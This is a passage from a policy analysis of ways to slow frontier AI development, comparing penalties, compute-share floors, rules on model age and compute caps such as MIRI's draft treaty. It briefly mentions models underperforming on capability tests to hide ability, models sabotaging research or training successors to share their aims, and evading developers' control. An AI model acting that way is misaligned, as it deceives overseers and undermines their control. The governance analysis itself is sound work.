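This charge is 4.8% of OpenAI's daily revenue and 3.6% of Anthropic's. If it covers only the 40,000 chips in the training run, it is $2.6 million a day. Newer chips cost more to rent, so doubling their rental price would bring in more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, the charge on 100,000 B200s would be $22.8 million a day.

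Large labs use far more computing power than this. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) mentions a reported contract with xAI that alone would cost $1.25 billion a month, or $41 million a day. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so a charge that doubled it would have taken 55% of the company's revenue. Doubling only the part for training, research and internal use would have taken at least 36%. Doubling the price of compute would therefore burden a large lab much more than the $1 million a day that senators have proposed as a minimum penalty.

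A daily penalty still might not stop a lab. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents had risen 120% since January for B200 chips and 35% for H100s, while AI use kept growing. The figures show that many buyers would pay twice January's price for B200s, but rising demand was pushing prices up, so they don't show how labs would respond to a penalty.

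A shortage of computing power can also make a penalty less effective. The researcher Lennart Heim, interviewed in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, expects AI companies to remain somewhat short of compute, because chip factories and power supplies take years to expand. If every existing chip has a customer, chip owners will at first pay a charge on all uses largely out of their profits, and almost as many chips will keep running, as long as the owners can still cover the cost of electricity. A charge on training alone would do more to slow new models, since labs could avoid it by using the chips to serve customers instead.

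The government would also have to choose what to charge for. It could charge a percentage of the rental price of chips, using as a reference the daily prices for four Nvidia chip models that S&P Global Energy announced in late 2026. The charge would then fall whenever rents fell, even if labs were training as much as before. A fixed charge per chip-hour would favour newer chips, which perform more operations per hour. Charging per operation would avoid both problems but would require more detailed measurement.

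### Prices or quantities

All these calculations depend on V, which the regulator doesn't know. The regulator could avoid needing V by limiting how much a lab may train instead of charging for it. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator that sets a price doesn't know how much the company will buy, while one that sets a quantity doesn't know how much the limit will cost. Weitzman showed that the better choice depends on whether misjudging the quantity or misjudging the cost does more damage.

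Suppose a regulator wants a lab to cut its planned training compute by 50%. The regulator expects the last percentage point of the cut to cost the lab $10 million and prevent $10 million of harm, so a charge of $10 million per point should produce the same result as a limit. But each point costs the lab $2 million more than the regulator expected.

The charge works badly if the harm changes steeply with the amount of training. Suppose each further percentage point of cut prevents $0.9 million less harm than the one before, while the lab's cost per point rises by only $0.1 million. Under the charge, the lab cuts training by 30% instead of 50%. Given the true costs, the best cut would have been 48%, so the charge misses it by 18 points and the limit misses it by two. Society loses $162 million under the charge and $2 million under the limit.

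With the two slopes reversed, the charge produces a cut of about 47.8%, which is almost exactly right, and loses only about $25,000. The limit again loses $2 million, because it forces the lab to make cuts that cost more than the good they do.

Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how fast the lab's cost per point rises, b is how fast the harm prevented per point falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the lab's costs. A quantity limit is better when b is larger than c. More uncertainty about the lab's costs increases the better method's advantage but does not change which method is better. Uncertainty about the harm does not affect the comparison, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

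For frontier AI, a training run's value to the lab is probably related to its danger. An unusually valuable run is likely to have produced an unusually capable model, which may also be unusually dangerous. Under a charge, the lab would train more in the cases where the regulator most wanted it to train less. Robert Stavins showed in a 1996 paper on environmental policy that this kind of correlation favours quantity limits.

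How steeply the harm rises with extra training is harder to judge. If a model becomes dangerous soon after it can do its own research or evade its developers' control, a little extra training near that point could cause immense damage, and a limit is clearly better than a charge. But nobody knows where that point is. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, the expected harm rises more gradually, which weakens the argument for a limit but doesn't remove it if the potential damage is large enough. A charge seems reasonable for training well below any plausible threshold, and a firm limit for training near one.

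If the penalty for exceeding a limit is only $1 million a day, a rich lab can treat it as a fee, so the regulator has in effect put a price on extra computing power instead of capping it.

Gan cites Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) for the finding that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, and a daily charge has the same problem. Suppose a day of training would earn each of two labs $20 million. The first lab's managers think the risk of a disaster costs their own company $15 million a day on average, and the second lab's managers think it costs theirs $1 million. A charge of $10 million a day would stop the first lab, but stopping the second would take a charge of more than $19 million. The lower charge would therefore leave frontier development to the less worried lab. A limit on computing power would restrict both labs equally, whatever they believe.

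### Ways to make penalties stronger

The simplest response is to make the penalty rise faster. If it started at $1 million and doubled every day, as Twitter's court-ordered penalty over the Trump warrant did, the daily penalty would exceed either company's daily revenue on day 9, and the total would use up Anthropic's $146.6 billion on day 18. The imaginary lab, with 60 days left, would have to stop, but a lab with only a week left could finish and pay $127 million in penalties.

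The managers also have to believe that a court will make them pay. A judge may hesitate to bankrupt a company that millions of customers depend on, particularly if the company disputed in good faith whether the rule covered its training run. If a tenfold increase in the penalty reduces the chance of collecting it from 80% to 10%, the expected penalty rises by only a quarter. A company also can't lose more than it has, so raising the penalty above the value of its assets doesn't add to the deterrent.

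Requiring a bond in advance would make collection nearly certain. Before a large run, the lab would deposit money with the regulator, which would keep some of it for each day of violation. The lab would have to sue to get that money back. US law already requires coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land before they begin surface mining. A bond of $2.8 billion would cover the weekly-doubling penalty for the imaginary lab's remaining 60 days. The p in the earlier example would rise from 0.4 to only 0.5, because a bond doesn't improve detection. OpenAI and Anthropic could easily post a bond of this size. A smaller developer might not be able to, so the rule would protect the largest labs from competition unless the amount varied with the size of the run.

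A regulator could instead set the maximum fine at the cost of the lab's largest training run. The maximum would rise automatically as runs became more expensive, and it would exclude unrelated income, such as Google's advertising revenue, when the violation concerns one AI model. But it is probably too small. The imaginary lab's whole run costs $192 million. If the lab is certain to be fined that amount, it will spend $384 million in total, so the fine deters it from starting the run only if the model is worth less than that to it. With an even chance of paying, the figure falls to $288 million. The managers of a frontier lab presumably hope for a much larger return. For a small but dangerous biology model, the maximum fine might be very low, even less than the lab's legal fees.

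The law could also make executives personally liable. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. British financial regulators can already fine senior managers, or ban them from the industry, for failures in the areas they run. A ban could deter a lab's managers even if a billion-dollar fine on the company would not, provided the law stopped the company from compensating them. Founders with billions of dollars in shares might ignore a personal fine but would probably take a ban or prison seriously.

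Guerreiro and colleagues found that liability for developers, combined with compulsory testing, could come close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it caused. But they studied liability for harm, which a manager who is sure a model is safe will not expect to face. Liability for continuing a forbidden run avoids this problem, because prosecutors need only prove that the manager knew of the order and let the training go on.

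## Limiting the share of computing power a lab may spend on research

A regulator that limits the share of computing power a lab spends on research doesn't need to know what a day of training is worth to the lab. The AI Futures Project published the most detailed plan of this kind in August 2026. It would require each frontier lab to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

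### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The AI Futures Project would start with its simplest measure, the pause in which labs may use their chips only to serve outside customers. Any chips that customers didn't need would have to sit idle. The group sees this as a stopgap that the government could impose almost at once and lift when a better measure was ready. The government could skip it if dangerous capabilities still seemed far enough away.

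A lab that saw the stopgap coming could generate large amounts of training data beforehand and train on it as soon as training resumed. The stopgap also halts safety research that needs chips. The group would like to exempt this research but thinks the exemption would be hard to write, because safety and capability research overlap so much.

The next step is to set two floors, or minimum shares. In the group's example, a lab must use 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, which it can do itself or support by donating compute to outside nonprofits. The imaginary lab with 100,000 chips would then have 5,000 for training and experiments, down from 55,000. The training run that needed another 60 days on 40,000 chips would need 480 days, or about nine months if the lab's stock of chips doubled every six months.

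The percentages are examples, and the group expects the government to change them. Officials would measure how capable the labs' newest models were, including unreleased ones, and raise the floors if progress was still too fast. They might use a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. A lab could respond by making its models do badly on those tests. The group thinks auditors would probably catch this, for instance by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appeared.

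The floor for customers would considerably change the labs' business. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, calculates from Anthropic's share prospectus that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. Counting free users, as the floor might, would raise that figure by an unknown amount. Even so, the company would probably have to shift a large part of its research chips to serving customers, and the plan works commercially only if customers want that much more computing power.

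The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits should begin around the time of what it calls the Automated Coder, an AI system so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Members' median estimates for its arrival range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose aggressive limits now, but all favour an immediate trial of milder ones so that officials and labs can learn how to implement them.

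### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

A minimum requirement for safety research gives a lab an incentive to label its ordinary research "safety". A regulator would have trouble challenging this label because the lab knows far more about its own work, and much of that work serves both purposes. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

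The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that auditors check whether the lab has published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. By default, the lab would publish all the results and code produced with its safety compute. It would have little reason to use that compute to find a better training method, because it would pay the whole cost of the discovery and then give it to every competitor.

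The incentive is weaker than it looks because a lab can still profit from a published discovery if it can use it sooner or better than its rivals, and it will know the result before anyone else does. Publication also doesn't stop the discovery from speeding up the whole industry. The group acknowledges this speedup and includes it in its forecasts, where safety research at the 25% floor advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would.

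Requiring labs to publish everything could also weaken safety research, because the most useful experiments often use a lab's newest models and code, and a lab that must publish the code may use older or simpler versions instead. The group would allow some exceptions agreed in advance, such as for code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve other exceptions case by case, but the auditors would make sure that any progress in capabilities was published.

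Because nobody has tried this, the group would start with a safety floor of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if labs spent all of it on capabilities. It would adjust the publication rules until they seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, and only then raise the floor towards 25%. The group also describes an alternative that it considers competitive, in which auditors would instead judge the research itself and estimate how much the lab stood to gain from any capability insights. The government would then set the floor according to the size of those gains.

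A floor of 25% is high compared with past commitments. Gan notes that in 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to work on controlling superintelligent AI. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, based on labels it called best-effort. The accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September sets no share.

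### How much slower research would be

Cutting a lab's research compute by 90% would not slow its research by 90%. Gan, in the November 2026 paper quoted earlier on Anthropic's pool of chips, describes the relationship with one equation:

research pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 (the Automated Coder) to 1 (an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task). The AI Futures Project calls the time between those two points the takeoff. K is all the compute the lab has, and x is the share it spends on capability research, so xK is its research compute. φ(F) is how much the lab's own models help with research, which increases as they improve. The exponent ε determines how strongly the pace of progress responds to research compute.

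Gan sets ε at 1/2 in his main scenario, so the pace is proportional to the square root of research compute. If a lab halves its research share, the pace falls to √(1/2), or 71% of what it was. If it cuts the share from 50% to 5%, the pace falls to √(1/10), or 32%. If, in that last case, safety research contributes as much to capabilities as another 5% would, the effective share falls only to 10%, and the pace falls to √(1/5), or 45%.

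An exponent below 1 is plausible because a lab with fewer chips can drop its least promising experiments first, so each remaining chip does more useful work on average. A single training run, however, slows roughly in proportion to the chips it loses.

The results depend heavily on ε, which nobody has measured well. The table uses Gan's assumptions that compute doubles every six months and that an unrestricted takeoff lasts 18 months. The last two columns are for the AI Futures Project's floors, including the contribution from safety research.

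| ε | Pace after halving the research share | Pace under the floors | Length of takeoff under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 62% | 25 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 45% | 28 months |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 31 months |

The initial pace under the floors is three times as high in the top row as in the bottom one, but the length of the takeoff differs by only six months. When research responds strongly to compute, a cut slows it more, but growth in the lab's chip supply also speeds it up more.

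With ε at 1/2, the floors would add about ten months to the takeoff. If publication kept safety research from contributing anything to capabilities, the floors would add about 15 months. The publication rules could therefore add up to five months in this scenario, about half as much as the floors add without them.

### Why a fixed share loses force

The equation also shows that a fixed share restrains a lab less over time, because it limits x while K keeps growing. A lab that has to halve its research share will have as many research chips as before once its total stock doubles, which takes six months at the rate Gan assumes. A fivefold cut, which reduces the pace to 45%, takes 2.3 doublings to offset, or about 14 months. These times do not depend on ε.

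Better models shorten these delays. In Gan's scenario, the models at the end of the takeoff make research ten times as fast as those at the start with the same compute. The lab with half its research share then regains its original pace after about four months instead of six, and the lab under the floors does so after about ten months instead of 14.

The lab is still behind where it would have been without the limit. Gan calculates that halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months (7.5 months if compute didn't grow). But the lab is again improving its models as fast as it was when the regulator decided the pace was too high.

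Compute may grow more slowly than a doubling every six months. That rate matches the growth in Anthropic's quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure, which quadrupled to $5.56 billion in the year to mid-2026, but Gan calls it a fast case. If compute doubled only once a year, growth would take 28 months to offset the fivefold cut. The limit itself might also slow growth, since a lab that may use only 5% of new chips for capability research has less reason to buy them. Gan does not model this effect. But a lab under the floors would sell far more to customers and might have more money for chips.

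A regulator could keep reducing the share to offset the growth. If the lab's total compute doubled every six months, the regulator would have to halve the share every six months to hold research compute constant, from 5% to 2.5% and then to 1.25%. At such small shares, errors in classifying the lab's work would matter more than the limit. If 2% of the lab's compute were wrongly labelled as customer service, actual research compute would be more than double the permitted 1.25%. An absolute ceiling on research compute would remove the need to change the share.

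### Whether customers or researchers should give up the chips

The AI Futures Project's floors move compute from capability research to both customers and safety researchers. Gan asks the narrower question of whether a regulator who wants more safety research should take the chips for it from customers or from capability research.

In Gan's scenario, a lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Without intervention, it completes the takeoff in 18 months. The danger is that humans permanently lose control of AI, and it has two sources. Keeping a capable model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet adds risk with each advance, however long the advance takes. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger from every later model.

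If the chips are taken from serving customers, new models arrive on schedule but customers get less service. Taking them from capability research slows the takeoff, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. However, dangerous models also stay in use longer, and customers wait longer for better ones.

Which choice is better for customers depends largely on whether the research chips can serve them after the takeoff, when Gan assumes the lab no longer needs those chips for capability research. If they can do so straight away, customers' share rises to 95%, and customers lose a great deal with every month of delay. It is then better to take chips only from customers during the takeoff. If the research chips are unsuitable for serving customers, customers' share stays at 45%. They then lose much less from delay, and it is better to take chips from capability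 research too. The better choice changes at a customer share of 63.5%.

It also depends on the lab's starting point. If capability research already takes more than 64% of compute, Gan finds that it should give up chips whatever happens later, because slowing it slightly adds little delay. Estimates for OpenAI fall on both sides of this figure, at about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that the company should take the compute for extra safety research from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

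Gan's main figures come from the case in which customers give up the chips. He allows them to lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. With a constant allocation, that frees enough compute to raise safety research from 5% to almost 15% of the total, and the modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the lab does most of the safety research early. More than a third of the lab's compute goes to safety at the start, and the share drops back to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Early safety research protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less because the lab's models are not yet very good.

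When Gan assumes an initial probability of 25%, the same policy reduces it to 14%. Gan adds up the risk over the whole takeoff as a number H and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39, and 25% to an H of 0.29. The policy cuts H by the same proportion in both cases, just under half. It would reduce an initial probability of 5% to 2.6%.

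The model therefore can't show how likely a catastrophe is, because Gan set that probability at the start. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the main evidence that safety research works. The group guessed that careful regulation could lower the risk to 40%, and Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. He acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are the same, an unrestricted takeoff ends in catastrophe 98% of the time, and a constant policy much like the one above reduces that to only 97%.

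In both the 51% and 14% cases, capability research keeps its 50% share throughout and every new model arrives on time, so these figures don't measure what limiting that research would achieve. With this loss of services to customers, letting the regulator slow research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point. The benefit is larger when customers lose more. If they lose 69% of their services during the takeoff, the best policy that leaves research alone lowers the probability to 30%, while one that also cuts research, mostly near the start, lowers it to 21% with a delay of under three months. That slowdown is still much milder than the one the AI Futures Project's floors would cause.

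In Gan's model, slowing research by cutting its share of computing power increases the risk if safety research is less than about 16% as productive as he assumes. This is because dangerous models are in use for longer, and researchers learn too little in the extra time to compensate. The problem may matter less in practice, because governments and companies could use the extra time for other things, such as better security, which the model omits. Still, the result means that the case for a slowdown depends on somebody using the time well.

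A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), describes how a regulator could benefit from the growth of compute. If a lab starts its takeoff a year late, its compute has quadrupled by then, and it can follow the original path with one eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan considers a lab that first puts all its compute into safety research, then begins the takeoff while still using every chip that capability research doesn't need for safety. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 8%, even though Gan assumes somewhat less productive safety research than in the 75% case. However, customers receive nothing for two years and lose 13% of their services over five. The AI Futures Project's stopgap instead gives everything to customers and nothing to safety research.

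### Limiting which models may do AI research

A regulator could restrict researchers' use of AI instead of restricting chips. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this or the floors, but not both. It suggests allowing labs to use a model for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.

Amodei made a similar idea one of the five principles in his outline of a federal law. He calls it a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

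Anthropic's wait begins when it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that the company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. He adds that Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

How much a wait matters depends on how often a lab finishes a better model. If it does so every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps researchers on the previous model about 16% of the time. Labs usually spend some days testing a new model anyway, so they may hardly notice the wait. A 60-day wait would keep researchers on the previous model two thirds of the time, a 90-day wait would keep them one model behind permanently, and the nine-month rule would keep them three behind. Parekh says Amodei's proposal would apply to significantly more capable models, so a lab might avoid the wait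 by improving its models in many small steps.

At most, any of these rules could remove the speed-up that labs now get from AI assistance, which grows as models improve. The Straits Times reports that METR, which evaluates Anthropic from inside, found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that is right, even a complete ban on AI assistance would leave Anthropic with slightly more than half its present pace. The nine-month rule would slow it less, since older models also help.

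Age rules, which require labs to use older models, slow research more later in a takeoff, because models are improving faster by then and older ones are further behind the newest. Halfway through Gan's 18-month takeoff, the newest model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the first Automated Coder did, so having to use a nine-month-old model would cut the pace by about a third. At the end, the newest model makes research ten times as fast as the first did, and the same rule would cut the pace by 85%.

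Floors, by contrast, have their full effect on the first day, when the lab has the fewest chips. The lab then reaches each later level of capability with more chips than it would have had at full speed. At the start, the AI Futures Project's floors reduce the lab's pace to 45% of an unrestricted lab's. At the top of the capability scale, the lab moves at about 80% of the speed an unrestricted lab would have had at the same level.

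Gan's equation can be used to compare the rules if φ depends on an older model instead of the newest one. The table shows how many months each half of the capability scale takes. It assumes that models improve continuously and, for simplicity, that the lab may use the first Automated Coder from the start.

| | First half of the scale | Second half | Whole takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
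| Floors of 70% and 25% | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| 90-day wait | 17.0 | 4.5 | 21.5 |
| Nine-month rule | 19.2 | 6.1 | 25.3 |

The floors add the most time overall, but less than one month of it comes in the second half of the takeoff, where Gan places three quarters of the danger. The 90-day wait adds only about a third as much time in total, but it gives people longer than the floors do to deal with the most capable models. A 14-day wait would lengthen the whole takeoff by less than a month.

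The exact figures depend on Gan's assumption that better models make research ten times as fast. If they help much less, age rules will do little to slow progress. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development can accept a rule they expect to be nearly harmless. In the group's own forecasts, as in the table, floors slow progress more at low levels of capability and the nine-month rule slows it more at high levels.

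The group would rather have the extra time late, when the risk of moving too fast is greater and the AI systems available could themselves help with safety research. The group also sees two further advantages in an age rule. The public would usually get to use a model before it took part in AI research, giving society some warning of what it could do. The rule would also delay the point at which a model might be able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its own aims.

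By the same standard, the group considers both kinds of rule inferior to a direct limit on danger, under which outside assessors would estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe and the government would cap it at, say, 1% a month. Gan says that limits on compute shares would fix when new models arrive but leave the risk uncertain, and that a cap on risk would do the reverse. The cap would work only if assessors could estimate such a risk and resist pressure from labs, and the group has doubts about both. Auditors can, by contrast, look up compute shares and the age of a model.

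An age rule still requires some judgement, because auditors would have to decide whether a model is helping with AI research or just answering an employee's question. Ideally the rule would exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, so that new models could help with those at once. The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version if labs abuse the exemption, which would combine the age rule with a minimum amount of compute for published safety research and forbid safety research on the rest of the lab's compute. Researchers who wanted a new model's help with safety would then have to publish what they did with it.

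## Limits on the total amount of computing power

An absolute limit on compute doesn't rise as a lab grows, unlike a limit set as a share of the lab's compute. A regulator could limit the size of each training run, the number of chips a developer holds or connects, or the supply of new chips and data centres.

### Runs, chips and supply

A ceiling on operations per run stops anyone from using more than a set number of FLOP to train one model. If the ceiling were 10²⁵ FLOP, the imaginary lab would have to end its 100-day run on day 8. But its 40,000 training chips could then train 12 more models of the same size before day 100, and the lab could use all its other chips for experiments. A limit on shares instead restricts the lab's research as a whole but allows a run of any size, given enough time.

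*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, would add any later fine-tuning to a model's original total, as Representative Obernolte's draft bill would. If a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the larger model's training would count too. Aguirre's example ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP, so the imaginary lab could finish its run and then use about six times as much computing power again to improve the model.

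A cap on chips limits how fast a lab can train models. With 10,000 chips, the imaginary lab would need 400 days for the training run it had planned to do in 100, and by then its methods would probably be out of date. It could still use those chips for anything, including using all of them for research. Several owners might also link their chips over a network, so the rule has to cover connected chips as well as those in one building.

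A limit on supply stops factories from making chips or companies from building data centres, but labs keep the computing power they already have. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national limit of this kind. According to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece that opposes the idea, their bill would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, as well as related exports.

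| Limit on | What stays legal | When it slows research |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per run | Any number of smaller runs, and all inference | At once, for the largest runs |
| Chips held or connected | Any use of the permitted chips | At once, if labs must give up chips |
| New chips and data centres | Any use of existing chips | Gradually, as planned growth fails to arrive |
| Share of compute spent on research | Research that grows with the lab's total stock | At once, but less as the stock grows |

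A ceiling on training also leaves a lab free to use its existing models to do AI research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists limits on inference among the powers authorities may need, partly to prevent uncontrolled automated AI research.

Researchers disagree widely about how much computing power a single training run should be allowed to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a maximum. The highest, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the lowest.

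### The MIRI draft agreement

The lowest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI. MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

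The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to any further training of a finished model, including models that existed before the treaty. The imaginary lab's 40,000 training chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 hours and 10²³ in less than two hours.

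These limits are far below the amount of computing used to train frontier models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid anyone to repeat either run. Scher and colleagues set the maximum low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because training methods will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

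The treaty's other main threshold is 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Companies would have to keep larger clusters in monitored facilities, where they could continue to run existing models for customers. The threshold doesn't limit how many chips a company may own.

The purpose of the chip threshold is to make a large secret run hopelessly slow. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, the format the treaty uses. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a reasonable assumption is that they achieve 40% of that speed. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost five months, would take 16 of them

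5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 7.9 × 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 2,500 years. Even at full speed it would take about 1,000 years. Using 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast, would halve these times.

The same cluster could exceed the treaty's lower limits much sooner.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Status under the treaty | Time on 16 H100s at 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Larger runs need approval | 18 days |
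| 10²³ | Maximum for further training of a finished model | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Maximum for any run | 5 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Banned | 2,500 years |

The chip threshold therefore protects very well against a secret frontier-sized training run, but much less well against someone who already has a capable model and wants to improve it, since six months is not a long time to wait. The treaty also limits an unmonitored cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would make it difficult to train the largest models there.

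An evader could also combine many small clusters. Finishing the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would take about 2,500 clusters with a total of 40,000 chips, worth $1.25 billion, and probably more because slow connections between sites waste time. The treaty would forbid this by treating chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would still have to find them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training could let large runs continue on small groups of untracked chips.

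Besides limiting compute, Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Approved runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an official list. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because models would otherwise keep improving through better algorithms.

### How much algorithmic research a cap would prevent

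Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, MIRI's Barnett (2025) examined how much a cap would have slowed past progress. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, or in their predecessors. For each improvement, he used the original paper, where it gave enough detail, to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

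Barnett then considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap limits the total operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, while a hardware cap limits the combined speed of the chips they may own and use. He found that about half of the improvements would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. About half would also have been possible with eight H100s, which is half of MIRI's threshold. He concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow AI algorithmic progress".

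The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, was one of the improvements that took little computing power to develop. Its inventors ran their experiments on a single machine with eight chips, using about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Sixteen H100s could repeat them in less than two hours.

The hardware cap and the FLOP cap would have stopped different work. Nine of the 36 improvements took a negligible number of operations, often because they only made the same calculations run more efficiently. Some of those nine still needed many chips for a short test. Researchers developed ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, on hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. A hardware cap of 16 H100s would have prevented that test, but a FLOP cap would not have. Barnett applied his FLOP cap to the total for all the experiments in each paper, so a cap on single runs would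 probably have prevented less.

The study probably understates the effect of caps in some ways. Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later work needed to show that a method still works in large models. He also left out secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and all improvements to later training, including reinforcement learning. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would stop unpromising experiments earlier and look for methods that suit small clusters. The study also gives every improvement equal weight, so it can't show whether the half that needed more compute was the more important half.

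Caps may have more effect in future. Among algorithmic improvements that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed rose about 2.5-fold a year. The speed of the hardware used for all improvements roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

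### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

Both MIRI papers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a lab that obeys a fixed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP can train a model next year that would take 3 × 10²⁴ today. After about five years and eight months, it can match a model that would take 5 × 10²⁶ today. If the ceiling halved the pace of algorithmic progress, so that the annual factor was √3, or about 1.7, reaching that level would take a little over 11 years.

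The regulator can lower the ceiling as AI models become more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts meet regularly to run a broad set of capability tests and lower the ceiling whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. The paper points out that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full approval of Parliament. Under MIRI's treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

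Lowering the ceiling should work for some years. A regulator that started with Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP and divided it by three every year would reach MIRI's 10²⁴ in a little over six years. Enforcement would become harder as the ceiling fell, because evaders would need fewer chips. Exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP within 100 days takes about 300,000 H100s, while exceeding 10²⁴ in the same time takes only about 300, which use less than half a megawatt.

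A panel that waits for test results will also act late, because somebody must first train the more efficient model. If that model is dangerous, lowering the ceiling won't remove it, and *The Closing Window* notes that nobody could verify that its owners had deleted every copy. Labs would also have a reason to hide their best methods from the panel. And some advances are sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary compute 7.2-fold, nearly two years' worth of ordinary progress. The regulator could prepare for such an advance by setting the ceiling seven times lower than seemed necessary, but this would ban more harmless training.

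The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall. At the same rate, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a fifth of an H100 after four years, roughly the speed of a top gaming graphics card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research instead. The reply therefore seems right for the first few years, while forbidden runs still need large clusters, but it doesn't hold for a pause lasting decades unless algorithmic progress slows considerably.

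### The hardwired pause

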